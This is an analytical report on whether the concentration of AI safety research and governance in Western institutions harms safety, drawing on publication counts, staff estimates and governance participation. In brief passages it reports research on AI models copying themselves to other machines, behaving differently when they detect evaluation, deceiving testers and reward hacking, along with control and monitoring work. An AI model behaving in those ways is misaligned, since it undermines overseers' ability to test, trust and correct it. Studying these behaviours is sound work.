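# The concentration of AI safety research and governance in Western institutions, and whether it is a safety problem

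## AI safety, its institutions, and the argument about where they are

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that direct how people build and use them. Both fields are young, and most of the people in them work in a handful of cities in North America and Europe. Some researchers and governments, many of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, argue that this concentration causes some dangers to be overlooked and so makes AI less safe. Others think it is unfair but not a safety problem, and still others think safety work goes better when researchers are close to one another and to the companies whose products they study.

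The argument is partly about which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start with the simplest account, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On this account, a study of a biased lending program qualifies as much as a study of a machine that escapes human control. They then argue that safety researchers and organisations often describe their field in ways that do not fit this account.

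### What the work is and who does it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides AI safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means finding out what a system can do and what damage could follow. An "uplift study", for instance, measures how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. Building trustworthy systems includes efforts to keep weapons-related text out of a model's training data. Control covers monitoring a running system and having ways to stop it. Societal resilience assumes that some failures will happen despite these efforts, and includes sharing incident reports and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

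More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, academics from Oxford and Tsinghua, staff of non-profits such as FAR.AI, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. A large share came from Chinese and Singaporean institutions, as one would expect of an exercise that Singapore organised, so the list of contributors is a better guide to the kinds of employer in the field than to their proportions.

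Company teams have the closest access to the most capable models, though they cannot always publish what they find. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers before release, mostly with an eye to how they would look. Universities offer more freedom and far less computing power: training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025. Non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the model-testing group METR try to combine speed with independence from the companies. Most of them live on donations, often from people with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. The best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has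 put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI.)

Governments later set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's task as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe those models are. Governance work overlaps with this testing. It includes legislation and international declarations, but also technical guides, whose writers have considerable influence over what counts as a proper test. In July 2026 an international network of AI safety institutes completed a guide for outside evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.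 The guide covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), how to draw out a model's full abilities and how to make results comparable.

### From Oxford and Berkeley to Bletchley

The modern field began with very few people. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces its organised form to 2000, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first aimed to build a safe and very powerful AI. It later turned to the dangers of such a machine, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

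Yudkowsky corresponded with Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher he knew from an online community of people hoping to radically improve human biology and lifespans. By 2003 Bostrom was at Oxford. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that the entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and that a small part of it, enough for a few salaries over three years, paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute studied the largest threats to humanity, and from the early 2010s it focused increasingly on AI. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies. In its submission to the REF, the British government's assessment of university research, Oxford credits the book and the institute with making AI safety a cause for philanthropists. Universities write these submissions to advertise their influence, but Ough's account supports the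 claim. According to Ough, Elon Musk, who had praised the book, gave the institute money that became the first major funding for technical safety research.

People and ideas moved from Oxford into the companies. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human judges prefer. Toby Ord, another early recruit, helped found effective altruism, whose donors later paid for much of the field. In California, the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco offered researchers resources that no university could match. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions,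 and how its members spread into technology firms, universities and policy organisations. Anyone with an internet connection could read the forums, but the jobs and funders were mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries as represented, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and the uses of AI in housing and health, but its agenda for action concerns frontier models, especially their risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

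Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, reported the summit's practical results to the British parliament. Britain launched the first AI safety institute. Governments and companies agreed that frontier models should be tested for safety before and after release, and seven companies, all based in the United States or Britain, published safety policies. The summit also commissioned a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report became a series, and the British institute houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the network of institutes dropped "safety" from its own name that December. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change to long-term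 priorities and the pace of AI development.

### The terms of the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction between model risks and deployment risks, which Orembo (2026) draws in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. A model risk comes from what a model can do. If a chatbot can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it can do so wherever it is available. A deployment risk comes from how an organisation uses a system and from the institutions around it. Software that a welfare office uses to stop people's payments, for example, would do more damage in a country where claimants cannot appeal to a tribunal. A model may therefore pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a place its testers did not consider.

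Official testers accept a narrower version of the same idea. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, compares the model to an engine and treats the system as the whole product around it. The same weakness that may lead a bare model to invent a historical fact may lead a shop's customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy. Orembo's category is wider because it includes courts, regulators and the press. The border between the two kinds of risk is also not sharp. Orembo cites a scientific panel's finding that translation systems have translated antibiotics as insecticides. That weakness is in the model, but it harms a patient only if somebody relies on the translation.

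Representation is also different from coverage. A region is represented when its people take part in the research or the decision, and covered when anyone, from the region or not, studies its languages, conditions and harms. Usman (2026), in *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, describes translating an AI safety flyer for schools in northern Nigeria into Hausa, a West African language with over 60 million native speakers. Usman found no Hausa word for "prompt", the instruction a person gives to an AI system, and adds that there are data for training language software in Hausa but no "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults. A London laboratory would improve coverage if it hired translators and ran such an exercise. Having a Nigerian researcher on the committee that decides which tests to run would be representation, even if the committee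 continued to test in English.

The geographical labels are even less precise. "Western" usually refers to institutions based in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, so a Kenyan who tests models in London works for a Western institution, while an American professor in Singapore does not. The label also overstates how much of the West is involved, since most of Europe and North America has little to do with the field.

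"Global South" has no agreed definition. For *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, a Stanford policy brief, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners, who used the term variously for certain regions, for low- and middle-income countries and for places with a colonial past. Singapore counts under a traditional regional definition, which includes all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea. It also counts as a former British colony, but not by income, because it is one of the richest countries in the world. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, prefers "Global Majority" and includes Southeast Asia in it, yet calls India's safety institute, launched in January 2025, the first in a Global Majority country, although Singapore already had one. Depending on whether Singapore is included, Kenya is either the only Global South country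 among the ten members of the international network of institutes or one of two.

China is also hard to classify, since it belongs to the Global South by region and income but builds some of the world's strongest models. Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise naming the country or community in question. Many of their interviewees thought the term "Global South" suggests backwardness, but some used it anyway because it helps their work get noticed in the United States and Europe.

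### The argument in steps

In March 2026, Anthonio Oladimeji published a short version of the case against concentration on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Oladimeji leads AI safety work in Nigeria from Ibadan and holds an appointment under the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. Oladimeji sets aside worthwhile projects that use AI to raise crop yields or diagnose disease, and gives three reasons to think that Africa's absence affects the safety of advanced AI.

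One of Oladimeji's arguments concerns values. Oladimeji writes that the people whose judgements train AI models are mostly Western, as are the texts and the ethical assumptions. While building language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, Oladimeji has repeatedly found that what models learn about mental distress or proper behaviour is wrong for West Africa. The post treats this as a failure of alignment, which means making a system act on the values it is supposed to serve. Another argument is that weak oversight could lead to catastrophe even without a rogue superintelligence, because humans could gradually lose control where regulators are weak, governments buy AI surveillance tools and disinformation spreads easily. The last is that Africa is largely absent from rule-making. Negotiators at the UN and elsewhere are settling norms that may last for decades, and African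 delegations arrive with few technical staff and little exposure to safety research. The post relies on one practitioner's experience and offers no counts or experiments, so it explains the argument but does little to test it. Oladimeji also conceded in the comments, as Usman reports, that African safety work exists and that the problem is partly its low visibility.

Behind this post, and behind Orembo's and Okolo's essays, one can make out an argument with four premises:

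1. Most AI safety research, and much of AI governance, takes place in a small number of Western institutions.
2. This concentration narrows or distorts what the field studies.
3. Some of what the field misses as a result matters for safety.
4. Wider representation would correct the fault.

The first premise can be checked by counting, and it could be true of research but false of governance. The second is a causal claim. To "narrow" is to leave subjects out, while to "distort" is to give the wrong weight to subjects already being considered. A tight-knit group could do either without the other. The third depends on the definition of safety. A welfare decision that can't be appealed counts as a safety problem under the simple definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Under a definition limited to catastrophes, it would count only if that decision, or many like it, could lead to one.

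The fourth premise is about the remedy, where the difference between representation and coverage matters most. If outsiders can study a region well enough, coverage alone would be enough. Orembo thinks that Africa needs its own institutions, able to produce evidence from African conditions, and that a place in existing forums would not be sufficient. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for both representation, through an African safety institute, and coverage, through tests in at least 25 African languages.

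What follows from the premises is less clear than it looks, because writers on the subject tend to draw three different conclusions together: that exclusion preserves inequalities of power, that it makes AI systems less robust, and that more people will come to harm. Okolo makes the first two claims in a single sentence. Suppose that no institute has tested how a popular medical chatbot performs in Hausa.

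The first conclusion is that this is unfair, because Hausa speakers bear a risk that other people chose not to examine, and they had no part in that choice. This conclusion rests on little more than the first premise and a principle about who should have a say, and it would hold even if the chatbot's Hausa turned out to be excellent.

A second conclusion, which rests on the second and third premises, is that the field assesses risk less accurately than it could. Its estimate of the chatbot's safety leaves out a large population, and would do so even if no clinic in northern Nigeria ever installed the product.

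The conclusion that concentration makes harm more likely is the strongest of the three and depends on more conditions than the other two. Clinics would have to use the chatbot, it would have to make the kind of mistakes that injure patients, and nobody else could have caught them in time. A test would also have to have led the developer to fix the chatbot or a health ministry to reject it. Any benefits of concentration count too. If researchers learn to control dangerous models sooner because they work in neighbouring offices, that gain has to be weighed against whatever they overlooked in Hausa.

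## Where AI safety research is done

Checking whether most AI safety research takes place in a small number of Western institutions requires deciding what to count. Papers are the easiest choice, but counting them favours countries with large universities and misses research that companies don't publish. Citations show whose work other researchers use. Staff numbers show how many people do safety work for a living, but may leave out a professor who spends half the week on it. Funding shows who can choose the research questions, and location shows which researchers are likely to meet. These measures can give very different results. For example, China ranks second in the world in safety papers but barely appears in a widely discussed count of safety staff.

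### Papers and citations

The broadest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. About 30% had an author at an American organisation, 18% at a European one and 12% at a Chinese one. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, the American share was 44%, the European share 17% and the Chinese share 18%.

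These figures use ETO's definition of AI safety research, which covers work that aims to make AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real-world use. This includes research on aligning AI with human values, explaining a model's output, removing bias and keeping a system accurate when its input is noisy. ETO excludes most research on public policy and privacy, as well as philosophical arguments about what fairness ought to mean. It also excludes work on indirect effects, such as an article on how widespread AI might destabilise certain governments. The definition therefore covers a wide range of technical work but little of the social research that would address many of the concerns of Oladimeji and other African critics, such as weak regulators and disinformation.

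ETO used a machine-learning model to identify the 45,000 articles. Staff first labelled a sample by hand. ETO then chose simple rules, many of them keyword searches, for flagging articles about safety, and kept those that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It used these rules to give rough labels to a larger set of articles, then trained the model on those labels. After testing the model, ETO ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. Some of the articles it picked out are not about safety, and ETO calls its totals estimates. These errors would distort the geography only if they were more common for some countries than for others, which could happen because countries favour different topics.

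The counting rules also affect each country's share. ETO's *Documentation* explains that a country gets credit for an article if it has at least one author there, so an article by a professor in Texas and a professor in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. Credit depends on the author's employer, not nationality. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Chinese is the most common language of academic publishing after English, but Chinese government policies have made the publication data hard for ETO to get. Including any safety research published only in Chinese would raise China's share, by an amount that is hard to estimate from outside China.

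*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that ETO has since moved the window forward by a year. The American lead is smaller in the newer data.

| Articles counted | United States | China | American articles for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023, all | 30% | 12% | 2.5 |
| 2018–2023, most cited tenth | 44% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 2019–2024, all | 21% | 12% | 1.7 |
| 2019–2024, most cited tenth | 30% | 16% | 1.8 |

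Part of the drop reflects changes in ETO's data rather than an American decline. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO rebuilt its records of authors' employers, which lowered some publication counts, and dropped a commercial database that had supplied about 7% of its publications. Growth rates within the newer release are a better guide because ETO used one method for all of them. In that release, the number of American safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 119% for British articles and 365% for Chinese ones. The gap is closing, though more slowly than the table suggests.

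The newer release suggests that published safety research is mostly Western, but about a third of the leading countries' output is not. Seven of the ten leading countries are Western (the United States, Germany, Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Italy), and organisations there contributed to about 21,800 articles. Organisations in the other three, China, India and Japan, contributed to about 10,000. These sums are rough because they count joint articles more than once and leave out smaller countries and articles whose authors' location ETO does not know. Among the most cited articles, the ratio is again a little over two to one, although Singapore and South Korea replace France and Japan in the top ten.

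Non-Western research is also well cited. About 13.9% of American articles and 13.5% of Chinese articles are among the most cited tenth, compared with the 10% expected if every country's work attracted the same attention. American articles average more citations, at 48 compared with 36 for Chinese articles.

This measure gives little support to the other half of the claim, that the work takes place in a small number of institutions. The ten most productive organisations together account for only about 8% of all the articles, and ten organisations account for about 18% of the most cited ones. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most articles overall, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Tsinghua has the most articles in the most cited group.

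A defender of the claim could reply that ETO measures the wrong field. The ten companies with the most safety articles include IBM, Tencent and the German car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which build frontier models and employ some of the best-known safety researchers. Much of what those two companies learn never becomes a journal article. ETO also counts a study of how well a car's camera works in fog the same as a study of whether a frontier model deceives its testers.

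### Narrower counts

Stricter definitions of AI safety produce much smaller counts. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Of these, 2,182 papers published between 2020 and 2025 were about safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over that period. Another count, covering three large machine-learning conferences, found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 accepted between 2019 and 2026. That count separates safety from fairness, general reliability and truthfulness, which ETO's definition largely combines.

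The second count is by organisation. About 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to a dedicated safety organisation, a training programme or a safety funder. MATS, a training programme centred on Berkeley, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind has at least one co-author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. All of these organisations are in North America or Britain, so the dedicated safety community is clearly concentrated in the way critics describe.

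The dedicated community's share of safety papers at these conferences is shrinking, however. It contributed to five of the nine papers in 2019 and to 150 of the 954 whose full text was available in 2026, or 16%. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations and donors that founded the field. The count may have missed some ties, because it relied on a prepared list of names and treated any laboratory not on the list as an outsider.

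The same difficulty affects any study that starts from known institutions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembles its collection of safety papers partly from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual authors. The list includes Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the UK AI Security Institute. This is a sensible way to find papers that their writers regard as AI safety, but the resulting collection is poor evidence of where safety research happens, because a collection that starts from laboratories in California and England will contain a lot of work from those places.

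The United States also leads in research on AI bias, which falls outside the "safety" label. It accounts for 48.7% of first-authored papers on the subject, according to *Whose fairness?* (2026).

### Staff, money and careers

Counting people gives a much smaller and more Western field. An estimate from September 2025 puts the full-time staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100, of whom roughly 600 do technical research and 500 work on governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler found organisations through Google and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. ETO must be measuring a larger field, because 1,100 people would each have had to write more than eight articles a year to produce the roughly 56,000 in its newer data.

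The estimate does not record location, but location is clear from many of the names. Of the 115 entries, five are Chinese: a research group at Peking University and four policy or governance organisations. Together they have about 45 staff, 4% of the total. No entry is recognisably African, Indian, Latin American or Southeast Asian. Staff are also far more concentrated than papers. The ten largest employers have about a third of the staff, and the largest, the UK AI Security Institute, has 75.

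A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the estimate left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves safety groups, and that academics often do safety research without using the name. The centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader noticed that the figures for past years had been revised upward since the 2022 edition, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers could be 50% to 100% higher. The list is decent evidence about the community that grew out of Oxford and the Bay Area. The absence of Lagos or Bangalore from the list is weak evidence that nobody there works on safety, because the compiler was looking for organisations that this community would recognise.

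Funding seems to be even more concentrated. In the count of three conferences, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, the American donor now called Coefficient Giving. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, has 10 acknowledgements, and the Future of Life Institute has 8. Acknowledgements don't show where the recipient worked, so an American grant may well support a student in Nairobi. These figures also leave out company salaries and government budgets, which pay for much of the work.

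None of these counts shows which countries the applicants and graduates of training programmes come from, or how grants divide between countries. This is a serious gap because MATS leads more conference papers than any other organisation on the list, so the people it admits have real influence on the field. Without figures on applicants, it is impossible to say whether few people in Africa or Latin America apply, whether selectors reject them, or whether they get in and then move.

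*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI talent migrates abroad, and describes the United States as the main destination. The estimate covers AI as a whole, but if safety researchers migrate similarly, part of the Western lead comes from people who grew up elsewhere. Under ETO's rules, their work would count toward their new employers' countries.

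Visas, pay and the advantages of working near the AI companies could all help explain such moves, but the counts don't distinguish between these causes. Some employers recruit on both sides of the Pacific. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes recruiters for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, speaking English and Chinese at the same event. The company has offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing. A researcher who moved between its US and Beijing offices could shift a paper from one country's total to the other's.

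AI safety research is hardest to measure at the level of cities. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs that increasingly shape AI research in general. London, which is prominent in the history of AI safety, is not among them. No comparable count exists for safety research, and the general count cannot substitute for one, because Beijing and Shanghai barely appear in the staff estimate.

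### Chinese safety research

China is the main reason to doubt that AI safety research is concentrated in Western institutions. In AI research generally, China has caught up with or passed the United States. Mainland Chinese institutions accounted for about 44% of the top 50 institutions' contribution at a major conference in April 2026, according to an analysis reported by the South China Morning Post. But ETO found, using data up to 2023, that Chinese authors were less prominent in safety research than in AI research overall. Safety was a small share of AI research in both China and the United States.

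The best record of the Chinese field comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks safety research and policy. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months, and identified 11 research groups that produced a substantial portion of them. After a two-week visit, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz reported in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. If Concordia applied the same standard throughout, output more than tripled in about two years.

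For comparison, Labenz also asked AI models for a rough estimate of output from the United States and other English-speaking countries, and got anything from 50 to a few hundred papers a month. The estimate is too imprecise to calculate a ratio from, but it fits ETO's finding that the United States leads severalfold, not by orders of magnitude.

Some AI safety research in China deals with the same kinds of model risks that Western laboratories study. Chinese researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other machines, and whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. A group published a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in October 2025. Others work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, also covers work on making AI models of proteins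 safe, which bears on biological weapons. Labenz thought that attacks on the models that control robots were perhaps more of a Chinese interest, but could find a Western counterpart for practically everything else. Labenz chose which papers to compare, however, and someone looking for parallels will tend to find them.

Researchers in China also take part of their agenda from events there. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, became a craze in China in 2026, and researchers responded quickly. As AI Safety in China reported, Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group published a security framework for it. The Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing it, and a team from a government-linked academy and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. A later issue of AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners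 for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, lists more technical papers on agent security.

The kind of institution differs more. China has almost no equivalent of the American non-profits in which a few people persuade a wealthy donor to fund an unpopular idea for ten years. Its safety researchers are mostly professors and their students, with ordinary academic careers, so a list of "AI safety organisations" will miss them. Labenz asked a professor with a long list of safety publications whether colleagues at lunch compared their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that.

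Companies and state-backed laboratories also do some of the work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, in partnership with Concordia AI, published a strategy for reducing frontier risks along with the results of its own tests (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The same issue covers DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from "reward hacking", or earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. China also has a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

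The number of AI safety papers from China is rising, but not everyone there shares the priorities of the researchers who write them. AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of very capable AI, but called this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely to happen soon. Chinese companies have also been slower than laboratories to act on safety. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese firms that had signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

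Chinese and Western researchers also have ties to each other. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub that will bring foreign researchers to Beijing and send Chinese students abroad. Speakers at the launch said it was modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, and presenters credited Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as inspirations. The speakers had counted about 16 such hubs around the world. The Western centres therefore influence the field more than their share of its papers suggests. Newcomers in Beijing are adopting these centres' research questions, even though a table of authors' addresses would show the field becoming more diverse.

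### Africa, India, Southeast Asia and Latin America

The critics' description is much more accurate if China is excluded. No African or Latin American country is among ETO's ten leading countries, either for all safety articles or for the most cited.

Most African AI safety research is done inside institutions with wider purposes. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, most of whom work in Africa, at places such as the University of Cape Town, Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council and Research ICT Africa. Five list employers in Britain, Canada or Luxembourg. A count by address would class those five as Western, although the paper presents its authors as researchers and practitioners from Africa. When the paper was written, the continent had teams that respond to computer security incidents but no dedicated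 centre for AI safety research and policy. Only 26.8% of the African states for which the paper had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

Some of the work is done on a smaller scale than an institute's, such as Oladimeji's programme in Ibadan and Usman's translations into Hausa. Neither would appear in a database of journal articles or a list of established organisations. There are no figures for how many people are involved. The staff estimate includes none of these groups, so its total for Africa is effectively zero, which is certainly wrong.

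ETO, which defines AI safety broadly, credits India with 2,327 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, nearly as many as Britain and well ahead of Canada. The yearly number grew almost sixteenfold over that period. Yet these articles average 13 citations, against 48 for American ones. This is partly because the Indian articles are newer and have had less time to collect citations, but even when articles are compared within the same year, only about 4% of India's are among the most cited tenth. Citation figures cannot show whether Indian articles are cited less because of their quality, their topics or the habits of readers elsewhere.

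Nearly all the visible research in Southeast Asia is in Singapore. It has 165 of the most cited articles, more than India, and Nanyang Technological University alone has 75. Singapore also has a government safety institute and a hub for independent researchers, which speakers at the Tsinghua launch mentioned alongside those in Berkeley and London. Singapore's position is weak evidence about Indonesia or the Philippines, which are far poorer and do not appear in ETO's leading ten.

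The evidence is thinnest for Latin America. Silva works in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, with a group called Black in AI Safety & Ethics, so the region has researchers who study the field closely. The number of other researchers there and their sources of funding are unknown.

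## Which countries take part in governing AI

The location of an author's employer shows fairly well where a paper comes from, but location shows less about governance, because a country can send a delegate to every meeting without changing the final text. People and governments take part to at least four degrees. Those who are consulted give their views, but nobody has to act on them. Advisers have a formal seat and see the text before the public does, but do not write it. Drafters choose the subjects and the wording. Deciders can adopt, reject or enforce a text.

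The claim that AI governance takes place mostly in Western institutions holds poorly for consultation and advice but much better for drafting. It is harder to say where decisions are made, because most international bodies in this field cannot make binding ones. The companies that build frontier models still make many of the most important decisions about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and describes most efforts to manage the risks as voluntary.

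### The 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Critics quote this figure more often than any other. The advisory body, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023, looked at which governments had endorsed each initiative.

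Two of the seven initiatives are sets of principles from 2019, one from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and one from the G20 group of large economies. Two more are the declarations of the first AI summits, at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The other three are a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union.

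| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 6 |

Every country in the Western group had joined at least one AI governance initiative, while eight in nine African countries had joined none. Three of the six African countries that had joined any (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

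The same report found that only seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. This finding means little, because these countries are the G7 and one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which no other country could have joined. The figure of 118, however, would be the same without the G7 statement, since every G7 country also belongs to the other six initiatives.

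The figure of 118 countries depends on what the advisory body chose to leave out. It counts countries absent from agreements that groups of mostly richer countries started outside the UN. The sample excludes regional agreements, two resolutions that the UN General Assembly passed in 2024, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in 2021. UNESCO has 194 member states. The advisory body states these exclusions plainly, but others tend to omit them when they repeat the number. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the 118 as not party to any significant international effort to govern AI, which is true only if UNESCO's Recommendation is not significant.

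The count also mixes different degrees of participation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's convention, but that none of them had signed it by July 2025. Egypt follows the OECD principles without being a member of the OECD. The count therefore includes Peru for helping to write a text and Egypt for accepting one. The chapter argues that inviting a country to sign an agreement that others have drafted is not real inclusion. That is probably too strict, because a government that adopts somebody else's principles has still made a decision, and may have saved itself years of work. But it has had no say in which problems the principles cover.

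Some of the initiatives are open to new members, but the advisory body says this may not bring in enough countries quickly enough, given how fast AI is spreading. It accepts that small groups are understandable at an early stage, when governments are experimenting, but argues that they become harder to justify as the rules become more settled.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that India and the African Union helped shape the outcome of the Paris summit in February 2025, but that over 100 countries still have no meaningful voice in governing AI. In April 2025 a summit in Rwanda produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. By July 2025 about 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or a draft policy, and Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru were among the Latin American countries with AI bills before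 their legislatures. Since 2024 the UN has also created a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI.

Repeating the 2024 count under the same rules would miss nearly all of this, because the rules exclude the UN, regional declarations and national laws. It would include the new Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, which has ten African countries among its founders, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Only six African countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so at least four of these ten must have been among the 118 countries that belonged to none.

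### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, part of a series commissioned at the Bletchley summit, lists its contributors by role and employer, so readers can compare the advisers with the writers.

The report is one of the least Western documents in the field, judged by who nominated its advisers. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel. The printed list names 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Seventeen of those countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are outside the West if Israel and Türkiye are counted as non-Western. The United States is not on the list, although the list is not presented as complete.

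The writers are a different group of 33 people under Bengio, the chair: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Thirty list an organisation in North America or Europe, and about two-thirds of the 33 list one in the United States or Britain. Two call themselves independent. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing is the only writer with a non-Western employer. No writer lists an organisation in Africa, Latin America, India or Southeast Asia.

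The report also has 24 senior advisers, whom it describes as leading international researchers. Two work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and one at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. The other 20 work for Western institutions. Reviewers from civil society and industry come from a wider range of countries and include the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's Digital Futures Lab and the Kenyan company Qhala.

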